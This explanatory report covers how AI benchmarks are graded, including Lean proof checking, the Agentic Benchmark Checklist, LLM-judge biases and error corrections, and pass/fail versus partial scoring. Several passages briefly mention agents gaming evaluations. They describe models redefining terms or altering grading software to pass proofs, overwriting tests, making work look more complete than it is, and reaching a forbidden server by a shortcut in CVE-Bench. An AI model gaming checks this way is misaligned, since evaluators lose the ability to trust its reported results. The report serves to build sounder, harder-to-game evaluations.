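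The grader should also check things the agent was supposed to leave alone. An agent that books the right flight but cancels another customer's ticket has not done the job.

### Formal proofs

A *proof assistant* is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language. Adamczewski and Bloom used one called Lean for a benchmark of 68 unsolved conjectures, most posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model must prove or disprove each conjecture, and Lean checks the proof, so the benchmark can be graded without an answer key.

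The grader accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the same statement as the evaluators' own copy, assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and passes a fresh check by Lean's core program. These checks stop a model from redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial or simply assuming the result. The grader runs separately from the computer where the model works, so the model can't get a proof accepted by altering the software there. In the first official run, GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures and four other models resolved none. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark now lists 17 of the problems as solved by people or AI systems.

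If the grading software works as intended, a wrong proof cannot pass, but the formal statement may not match the problem the evaluator meant to pose. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) reports such faults in at least three olympiad problems from miniF2F, an older collection of competition problems written in formal languages. Some of the formal statements were weaker than the originals, so a model could prove them correctly and get credit for problems it hadn't solved.

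Mistranslation can also make a problem impossible to prove. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) identifies 16 such problems in the collection, caused by errors such as missing brackets. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) proposes that builders write a formal proof of every problem before releasing the benchmark, which would catch these cases but isn't possible for unsolved problems. For the Erdős conjectures, Bloom instead reviewed the 18 statements that software had translated, while the other 50 came from a public library of formal statements.

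A false fail is also possible when the statement is correct. A model may find a valid argument but be unable to write it in Lean, perhaps because the argument relies on known results that are not yet in Lean's library. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may therefore substantially underestimate mathematical ability. The benchmark very reliably measures the ability to produce formal proofs, which is narrower than the ability to do mathematics.

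### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues described many of the errors above and turned them into a checklist for tests of AI agents, which separates two requirements. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability in question. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. τ-bench violates task validity because the do-nothing agent can succeed without knowing the airline's rules. The weak tests in SWE-bench Verified violate outcome validity.

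The outcome checks depend on the grading method. For text matching, the builder should account for equivalent wording, negation and responses that list every possible answer. For unit tests, someone should review the tests and measure how much of the code they exercise. For state checks, the answer key should include every state a successful agent could reach. A third part covers reporting, including whether the builders disclose known flaws and estimate their effect.

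Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. When they used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, they removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. Which items a benchmark fails is more informative than how many it satisfies, because every item counts for one point. A benchmark loses as many points for omitting a guide to interpreting its results as for leaving its tests where an agent can overwrite them.

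### Cheap checks before and after a run

Evaluators can find many of these faults in an afternoon. The software company could start by running its tests on the original programs with their planted bugs. An agent that did nothing would leave the programs in this state, so it should fail all 40 tasks. For a benchmark with written answers, the evaluator can submit an empty reply to every question, then a reply that lists every plausible answer.

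The company should then check that its own *reference solution*, a fix it knows to be correct, passes every task. This catches broken software, wrong keys and impossible tasks. It doesn't catch tests that are too strict, because the same person usually writes both the tests and the reference solution. For example, the original pylint fix passes the pylint tests because it contains `get_annotation`. A better check is to give the complaint to a second programmer who hasn't seen the tests and see whether their fix passes too.

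The company can look for weak tests by writing deliberately wrong solutions. One might hide the error message without fixing the fault, and another might fix only the example in the complaint. If either passes, the tests need more cases.

After a run, the evaluator should look first at surprising results, such as an easy task that every model fails or a hard one that every model passes. Zhu and colleagues found one of the bugs in CVE-Bench because agents kept succeeding at the same attack. The agents could contact a supposedly forbidden server directly, without attacking the website.

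Reading failed attempts is the most direct way to find false fails, but an evaluator who reads only failures will correct the score only upwards, so it is better to read a random sample of passes too. If a random sample of 30 passes contains no false passes, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that fewer than one pass in ten is false. If it does contain some, the evaluator can use the sample to estimate a corrected score and repair the grader.

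Automatic grading makes such repairs quick if the evaluator has saved the attempts. The company can fix a faulty test and regrade all 200 attempts in minutes without running the model again. If the fault is in the complaint that the model read, though, the company has to correct the complaint and rerun that task, because the old attempts responded to the faulty version.

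## Grading with a language model

Fixed rules and tests can't grade everything. Suppose the software company also wants the model to write the user a short note explaining what was wrong with the program. A good note can take many forms, and a test suite can't check whether the explanation is right. The company could have an engineer read every note, or it could use an LLM judge.

### What the judge sees and returns

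The prompt for an LLM judge contains the task, the attempt, and grading instructions, and often a reference answer or rubric. The judge usually writes some reasoning and then a label or number in a fixed format, which software reads and records as the score.

An agent can produce more text than a judge can read at once, so the evaluator has to decide how much of the attempt to include. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that manage email and calendars. Its judge receives the user's request, the agent's final answer and a shortened record of the agent's actions, which limits how well it can verify any single action. If the agent claims to have moved twelve messages but the record omits that step, the judge cannot check the claim. *EmailBench* therefore adds fixed checks of the mailbox or the answer where possible, and the judge and the checks each count for half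 the score. But 43 of the 206 tasks are graded by the judge alone.

In *direct scoring*, the judge grades one attempt by itself. In *pairwise comparison*, it picks the better of two attempts at the same task. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a survey of the early research, recommends direct scoring for fairly objective questions, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, and pairwise comparison for subjective ones, such as tone. Pairwise comparison only ranks models, so a model that wins 70% of its comparisons with a weak rival may still do most of the tasks badly.

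Marking a rubric is a form of direct scoring in which the judge decides whether the attempt meets each criterion and software adds up the points. The evaluator, rather than the judge, decides how many points each criterion is worth, and can see which criteria a model tends to miss.

### With and without a reference answer

A judge given a reference answer only has to compare two texts, as in the answer matching that Chandak and colleagues recommend. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, checked its judge on 300 answers that people had labelled using the reference answers. The judge gave the same label about 93% of the time.

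An LLM judge can agree with human raters on most answers and still have a large bias. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, reports that an LLM judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge failed an answer that people considered right in 10.8% of all cases, but passed one that they considered wrong in only 0.9%. As a result, GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.1% by the judge's labels, compared with 72.0% by the human labels. One cause was that the judge could reject an answer that was consistent with the facts but less specific than the reference.

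Without a reference, the judge has to work out for itself whether the answer is right. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Krumdick and colleagues that judges fail on problems they can't solve themselves. This is a problem when testing the leading models, since there may be no stronger model to act as judge. A reference helps less when right answers can look very different, as with proofs and research code. Evaluators often write a rubric for such tasks.

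### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can replicate 20 machine learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agent gets a paper and has to write all the code and run the experiments, without using the original researchers' code.

Each paper has its own rubric, which took several weeks to write with the help of one of the paper's authors. The rubric is a tree that divides the whole replication into the paper's main contributions, then into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these smallest requirements. The judge passes or fails each one, and software then calculates the score at each higher level as a weighted average of the scores directly below it. If one experiment has twice the weight of another, and the agent meets half the requirements for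 the first and all of them for the second, it scores (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 3, or about 67%.

Some requirements concern whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper's. Before grading, the evaluators run the agent's code on a fresh machine so the judge can distinguish real results from numbers the agent typed in. The judge then marks each requirement separately, using the paper, the whole rubric and the ten most relevant files from the submission.

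An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, while a judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini costs about $66. To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand. On average, o3-mini gave the same mark as the experts for 83% of the requirements, compared with 48% for random marking. OpenAI's o1 reached 84% but cost $830 per paper.

That 17% error rate can't apply equally to all submissions. If the judge wrongly passed 17% of unmet requirements, hardly any agent could score below 17%, yet an agent based on o3-mini scored 2.6%. One reason is that a submission automatically gets zero for everything except the code if it has no script to run the experiments. Another may be that the experts graded partial replications, which people had made from scratch or by altering the original code. Such a sample shows little about how the judge treats nearly empty work, or work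 that an agent has made to look more complete than it is. Starace and colleagues would like to see judges tested on adversarial submissions.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, also from 2025, grades answers to health questions. It has 5,000 conversations with patients or health workers and 48,562 grading criteria, according to *Medmarks* (2026). OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

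Each criterion carries points, which are negative for errors and dangerous advice. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total. Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted and −8 for suggesting an antacid first. An answer that only tells them to call an ambulance scores 10/15, or 67%. If it also suggests an antacid first, it scores 2/15, or 13%.

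OpenAI used *macro-F1* to compare its judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians. For the label "met", F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the cases in which both judge and physician chose "met", FP those in which only the judge did, and FN those in which only the physician did. *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Macro-F1 is useful here because the physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. A judge that always answered "met" would agree with them that often, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44.

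As the judge, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which OpenAI describes as roughly the level at which physicians agree with each other. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the 29,511 cases behind this comparison, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. The cases cover only 34 criteria that physicians had agreed on and that recur across many conversations, so they give no direct evidence of how well the judge marks the tens of thousands of criteria each written for a single conversation.

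Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Most of the variation was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Evaluation builders could therefore reduce disagreement by adding missing context and clarifying ambiguities, but only slightly, because these problems explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

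A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still give the wrong grade if the rubric doesn't suit the people who will use the model. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the conversations and their criteria for Japan. A criterion that is only translated may still require a foreign emergency number, so a model that correctly tells a Japanese user to dial 119 gets no credit. For the criteria that the researchers changed, the judge's verdict differed between the translated and adapted versions in 17.7% of cases. Some of this is noise, since regrading without any change altered 7.3% of verdicts. The ranking of the 18 models tested stayed broadly the same, so it would not have revealed the problem.

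### Judges of mathematical proofs

QEDBench tests how well language models grade proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues had five models write more than 1,300 proofs for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more counts as a pass. Seven models then graded the same proofs.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Bad proofs passed | Good proofs failed |
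|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

The two approximate figures follow from the others in their rows. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, but it passed two in five of the proofs they failed. It also failed many good proofs, which offset most of the wrong passes and made its pass rate look accurate.

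When Gonzalez and colleagues replaced the six-level scale, which lets a judge give a flawed proof a generous 0.9, with a strict pass or fail, the same judges were lenient in the same way. This suggests that the scale doesn't cause the leniency. The researchers also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, which penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between its scores and the experts' barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67, and they concluded that better instructions have little effect. Unlike the pass/fail experiment, this one is weak evidence, because the experts had used only the more permissive rubric, so a judge that followed the stricter one perfectly would have moved away from their scores.

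The errors also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's scores were 0.14 too low, apparently because the judge didn't accept proofs that skipped routine steps, as experts do. Lowering every score by the same amount would make those complex analysis scores even less accurate.

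Judges are often lenient towards wrong answers outside mathematics too. Gonzalez and colleagues cite *Beyond consensus*, a 2025 paper by Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, in which judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. An early study found a similar imbalance when GPT-3.5 judged summaries. Models newer than the QEDBench judges, such as GPT-6 Astra, may well be better at spotting a broken proof, but an evaluator would have to check that against expert grades.

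### Position, length and own-model preference

A judge with *position bias* favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time. If model A's answer always comes first, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The evaluator can run each comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and count a tie when the verdict changes. This removes A's advantage and shows how often the order, or chance, decides the result. Order may also matter when grading a single answer. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used a method that scores an answer against a reference twice, once in each order, and averages the scores.

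*Length bias* is a judge model's tendency to score longer answers higher because of their length. It is hard to isolate because longer answers often contain more correct information. One test is to pad answers without adding information and see whether their scores rise. A rubric can favour length even if the judge is unbiased, since an answer that mentions more things tends to meet more criteria. Whether that is a fault depends on the construct. Someone with chest pain needs to quickly find the advice to call an ambulance, so a rubric for emergencies could deduct points from answers that bury it.

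Formatting can have a similar effect. In QEDBench, the grades from Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick rose slightly with the amount of mathematical typesetting in a proof. The correlations were 0.169 and 0.157, so typesetting accounted for less than 3% of the variation in each model's grades. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such pattern.

Judges may also prefer answers from their own model or related models. Singh and colleagues used the same GPT-5 service as their judge and as one of the eight systems they tested, and they didn't measure this effect. GPT-5 came last, so any favouritism didn't lift it above another system, but its score could still have been too high. Gonzalez and colleagues measured the effect on the grading of proofs. After they adjusted for the quality of each proof and the strictness of each judge, proofs from the judge's own model family scored between 0.014 lower and 0.033 higher,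 a negligible difference. This may not hold for tasks such as writing emails, where style is a larger part of quality.

As a precaution, evaluators often compare several judges from different companies. In *AMA-Bench*, the main judge agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of answers. Agreement like this makes a preference specific to one model family less likely, but the comparison can't detect a fault that all the judges share, such as leniency.

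### The arithmetic of grader error

The formula for a faulty rule-based grader also applies to an LLM judge that passes or fails each answer. With p again the true share of right answers, f the share of right answers that the judge fails and g the share of wrong ones that it passes, it simplifies to

expected score = g + p(1 − f − g)

Suppose a judge fails a fraction f = 0.1 of right answers and passes a fraction g = 0.2 of wrong ones. Each point of real improvement then raises a model's score by 1 − f − g = 0.7 points. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 62%, and one that is right 30% of the time scores 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 41%, so a real gap of 30 points shrinks to 21. This judge overrates models whose true accuracy is below g / (f + g), about 67%, and underrates those above it.

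An evaluator who knows f and g can work backwards from the score s:

p = (s − g) / (1 − f − g)

For the two models, this gives (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 60% and (0.41 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 30%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

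The evaluator can estimate f and g only from answers that people have also graded. Suppose the software company has an engineer label 100 good notes and 100 bad ones, and the judge fails 10 of the good notes and passes 20 of the bad ones. These rates are themselves uncertain, so the company has to include that uncertainty in its result. With n judged answers, m₁ labelled right answers and m₀ labelled wrong ones, Lee and colleagues give

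variance ≈ [s(1 − s)/n + (1 − p)² g(1 − g)/m₀ + p² f(1 − f)/m₁] / (1 − f − g)²

If the judge grades 1,000 new notes and passes 62%, the standard error of the corrected score is 4.1 percentage points. If the company had treated the judge's labels as correct, it would have calculated a standard error of only 1.5 points.

But if the engineer had instead graded 200 of the new notes, chosen at random, the standard error would have been 3.5 points, so the 1,000 judged notes did not make the estimate more precise. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone, assuming the judge can grade as many answers as needed. A judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers has to grade at least 85% of each correctly, and more unless the model's true accuracy is near 50%.

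None of the seven judges tested was good enough on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies. But even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

A weaker judge could still save work if the company used the same 200 labels to correct the scores of every model it tests later. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the new model is right much more or less often than the models in the labelled sample. But the correction requires f and g to stay the same.

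### When the error rates differ between models

Some models' wrong answers are more convincing than others'. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and model B 55%. The judge fails 10% of right answers from either model, but passes 20% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's. A then scores 62% and B 67.5%, so the worse model leads by 5.5 points. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on A gives A 60% and B 67.9%, which widens B's lead to 7.9 points. The lead grows because the correction divides every difference between scores by 0.7 (0.9 − 0.2), including differences caused only by the judge's errors.

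Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where the answer key gives each model's true accuracy. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. After a correction that used the same judge error rates for both models, Gemma's estimated accuracy was 33 points lower than Qwen's, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49.

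The judge was poor at grading both models, especially Gemma. The value of 1 − f − g was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, where 0 means that the judge is no better than chance. Correcting each model's score with the judge's error rates for that model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better.

Fiedler also tried PPI++, a method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them:

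estimate = share of the labelled answers that are right + λ × (judge's score on all the answers − judge's score on the labelled ones)

The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In biology, PPI++ correctly estimated that Gemma was ahead. The estimated lead was 15 points, with an interval of 6 to 24 that still did not contain the true value.

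An evaluator can check for the problem by measuring 1 − f − g separately for each model. If the values clearly differ, the models shouldn't share a correction. Sharing one can still give a wrong result when no clear difference appears. On mathematics questions, the two models' values of 1 − f − g didn't differ significantly and their true accuracies were almost equal, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler found PPI++ the most dependable method overall, but it needs a new set of human labels for every model, which removes much of the saving from using a judge.

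### What "no human input" can mean

An LLM judge can grade answers without anyone reading them. People still have to write the rubric or the reference answers, and label a sample of answers to find out how often the judge is wrong.

Evaluators also have to decide how good the judge needs to be. Because experts disagree with each other, the judge shouldn't be expected to agree with them perfectly, and many evaluators compare it with a typical expert. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labelled a sample of the answers. For whether a proposed law was valid, kappa was 0.82 to 0.91 between pairs of experts and 0.82 between the judge and the experts' combined labels.

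It is better to write down such a standard before looking at the results, as *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) does. Three senior physicians marked 159 answers, and each physician was compared with the other two. The judge is accepted if its macro-F1 is at least as high as the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes the physicians' average. The second condition makes it easier for a judge to pass when there is less evidence about it, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval.

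Matching the experts' rate of agreement isn't enough either, because a judge's mistakes may all be in the same direction, as nearly all of them were on the legal questions. Evaluators should report f and g separately, with confidence intervals, for each model they compare.

If the company switches to a new judge, it can run that judge on the notes its engineer has already labelled. If it tests a new model, the engineer should label some of that model's notes too, since the judge may misgrade them in new ways. The company needs these labels to estimate how often the notes are right, because the judge's verdicts alone show only how often it approves of them. An engineer who spends a minute or two on each note could label 100 in an afternoon.

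## Pass/fail and graded scores: what each one tells

An attempt that passes nine of the software company's twelve tests scores 0 under pass/fail scoring and 0.75 under graded scoring. Averaged over many attempts, the pass/fail score estimates how often the model finishes a job, while the graded score estimates how much of a job it typically completes. The two averages can rank models differently, and they need different numbers of tasks to reach the same precision.

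### The case for pass/fail

A pass rate is easy to interpret, since 62.5% means the model fully repaired 62.5% of the programs. An average graded score of 0.8 is harder to interpret, because the model might have fully repaired 80% of the programs and made no progress on the rest, or got four-fifths of the way through every program and finished none. The company would be happy with the first result but could do little with the second, since it can't ship a partly repaired program.

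A binary score also gives no credit for easy first steps. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that require research, such as a carmaker's gross profit per vehicle. Each answer earns 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, with 0.25 given for an attempt that is only marginally relevant. A model that made only such attempts could score close to 25%, which is above the weakest model tested (16.8%) and not far below the strongest (33.4%).

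*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a binary headline score for AARRI-Bench, a set of 82 tasks of the kind a research intern might do. In one task, the agent reviews a manuscript with made-up data, which a person can easily spot because all the results end in the same digits. Almost every agent missed this and criticised smaller flaws instead. One of these agents came close to meeting many of the scoring criteria, so a graded score could have rewarded its review even though it missed the fabrication.

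Wang and colleagues also worry that partial credit could misjudge a valid approach if the test scripts are incomplete. This is a weaker reason, because a faulty test distorts a binary score more than a graded one. Suppose a task has six tests, roughly the number in AARRI-Bench, and each wrongly rejects 2% of correct attempts. If the errors are independent, a correct attempt loses 2% of its marks on average under graded scoring but has an 11% chance of failing under binary scoring.

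### The case for graded scores

A binary score can't distinguish between models that all fail. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model had finished it before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which did so in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026.

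Every earlier model therefore had a pass rate of zero, even though Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, completed an average of 16 steps. A government that followed only the pass rate would have seen no progress until a model took over the whole network. AISI later used the average number of steps to judge that the open model GLM-5.2 gets as far as Claude Opus 4.5. The pass rate could not have shown this, because Opus 4.5 had a pass rate of zero.

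A pass rate from ten attempts is also very imprecise. A model with a true success rate of 26% fails all ten attempts about 5% of the time, so ten failures don't rule out a substantial success rate.

The average number of steps can also be misleading. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, or 220 in total. Its three complete attempts account for 96 of those steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of its lead came from the attempts it finished, which you can't tell from the average alone.

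Steps also differ in difficulty. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. If every step were equally hard, and each attempt ended at the first failure, they would have finished about 22% and 46% of their attempts. Opus 4.6 finished none and Mythos Preview finished 30%. Chance could explain part of this difference, but some steps are probably much harder than others. A model can get stuck at a hard step and never reach the later ones. On Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. As AISI notes, its failure is not necessarily evidence that it is bad at attacking industrial systems.

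Sometimes the two scores agree. The Decoder reproduces an AISI chart in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also averages about 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 also finished 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10.

### When every model passes

AISI has since built harder ranges. On the hardest, Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The pass rate separates Sol from the two Astra models, but it can't show which Astra model is better.

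A count of completed steps would not distinguish the two models, since both completed every step, but cost does. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, but its reliability is still uncertain, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would do that about one time in twenty. A setup error also gave both models more initial access than AISI had intended, so the range they solved was easier than the one AISI had designed.

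AISI delays the ceiling effect in its suite of shorter cyber tasks by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate how performance falls as tasks get longer. The limit keeps models comparable over time but understates what they can do. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so adding harder tasks would improve the suite more than using a finer score.

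### Two scores from the same runs

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and emails. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The original OSWorld used pass/fail scoring, which gave an agent that missed only a final check the same score as one that did nothing. The new version averages about 27 checkpoints per task.

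*RSIAgent* (2026), which tests agents on 82 of the tasks, gives the formulas for the two scores. If task i earns a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks, then

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with a score of exactly 1) / N

These are some of the results from *OSWorld 2.0*. In the batched setting, the agent could make several tool calls in one step.

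| Model | Tool calls | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | batched | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | batched | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | batched | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | single | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | single | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | single | 4.6% | 22.3% |

With batched calls, Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 5.2 points on the binary score but trails it slightly on the partial score. Batching raised Opus 4.7's binary score by 4.3 points and left its partial score almost unchanged. The rankings may differ because GPT-5.5 more often made some progress without finishing. It scored zero on only 19% of the tasks, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7. But the binary lead has a standard error of about 4.9 points if the two sets of results are independent, so the difference in rankings could be due to chance.

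The partial score is more informative about the longest tasks. On tasks that take a person more than 163 minutes, every model in the comparison had a binary score of zero, but partial scores stayed high. An evaluator would need the partial score to tell whether next year's agents are getting better at these tasks, at least until some agent finishes one.

A buyer might draw different conclusions from the two scores. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task and GPT-5.5 about $26. For nearly three times the price, Opus 4.8 makes slightly more progress according to the partial scores, but finishes about 60% more tasks according to the binary scores. The buyer can also use the binary score to work out the cost per finished task, about $350 for Opus 4.8 and $200 for GPT-5.5. They can't do this with partial scores unless they know what an unfinished task is worth.

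Wang and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model and harness on AARRI-Bench and recorded both the pass/fail score and the share of tests passed. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 with a simple harness, completed 68.3% of the tasks and passed 89.7% of the tests. Across the combinations, the two scores differed by 19 to 36 percentage points, and failed runs still passed an average of 52% to 66% of their tests.

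These figures don't necessarily mean the failed runs were nearly right. If three of a task's six tests check that a report exists and has the right format, an agent can pass half the tests with a worthless report. An evaluator would have to look at which tests the agents passed, because a few hard tests that almost every agent fails may be the ones that measure the construct.

Here too, models can rank differently on the two scores. In the same harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed more tests than DeepSeek-V4-Flash (83.4% against 80.7%) but completed fewer tasks (54.4% against 57.1%). This is weak evidence about which model is better on either measure. Each agent made only one attempt per task, and with 82 tasks a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of 5.5 points.

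An evaluator who saves the result of every test can report both pass/fail and graded scores without further testing. They should choose the headline score before seeing the results, or they may be tempted to pick the one that favours a particular model.

### Error bars and sample size

If a model attempts n tasks once each and passes a share p of them, the standard error of its pass rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

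With 100 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

An evaluator can work out in advance how many tasks a comparison needs. The usual approximation, which *evalci* (2026) builds into a software library for comparing models, treats the results as two independent proportions:

tasks per model ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

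The 1.96 gives a 5% chance of finding a significant difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The evaluator needs about 1,560 tasks per model to distinguish a model that passes 50% of tasks from one that passes 55%. With the software company's 40 tasks and one attempt at each, the gap would have to be about 30 points for the evaluator to have the same chance of detecting it.

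Evaluators can use far fewer tasks if they give both models the same ones and analyse the difference in their scores on each task, which is called *pairing*. Tasks that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, and subtraction removes this shared difficulty. If the correlation between the two models' results is 0.5, the comparison needs about 780 tasks instead of 1,560, and if it is 0.8, about 310. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Wang (2025) for the similar conclusion that a paired analysis can be several times more powerful.

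Clustering has the opposite effect, because tasks from the same software project tend to succeed or fail together. A second task from that project therefore adds less information than an unrelated one. If tasks come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the evaluator needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many tasks. Groups of five with a correlation of 0.3 raise the requirement from 1,560 tasks to about 3,430. Repeated attempts at one task are also correlated, so an evaluator can't count them as separate tasks.

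Ignoring clusters can make a result look much more precise than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. At that rate, a reported standard error of 3 points would actually be between 5 and 7.5 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for paired and clustered results. For each pair of models, Miller recommends reporting the difference, its standard error and the correlation between the scores. Evaluators can also reduce noise by sampling several answers to each question or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to its next token. On a multiple-choice question, for example, a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.7 can score 0.7 instead of 1 or 0 at random. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce the variance.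 A lower temperature may make answers more repeatable, but it changes the conditions of the test.

The right error bar also depends on whether the claim covers only the benchmark's own questions or all similar questions. NIST notes in its summary of AI 800-3 that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider set of similar questions.

NIST also compares two question sets on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, success depended more on the question. On questions about logical fallacies, a model was more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another. An evaluator would therefore gain more from adding new questions to the table set and from repeating attempts on the fallacy set.

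Comparing many models can also produce false positives. The main results for AARRI-Bench cover 16 combinations of model and harness, which make 120 pairs. If all 16 were equally good, about six pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. The *evalci* library corrects for every comparison, including those the evaluator doesn't plan to report.

### Variance and the loss from splitting a score

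A graded score can't have a higher variance than a binary score with the same mean. If s lies between 0 and 1, then s² is never larger than s. The average of s² is therefore at most the average of s, which is p. Since the variance is the average of s² minus p²,

variance ≤ p − p² = p(1 − p)

A binary score always reaches this limit, and a graded score stays below it if any attempt gets partial credit.

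Two AARRI-Bench tasks illustrate the difference. On both, the 20 combinations passed an average of 45% of the tests. On the first task, nine combinations passed every test and the rest passed none, so the standard deviation was nearly 50 points. On the second, only one combination passed every test and most of the others passed some, so the standard deviation was 27 points. An evaluator would need about 3.4 times as many results from the first task as from the second to estimate the average with the same precision.

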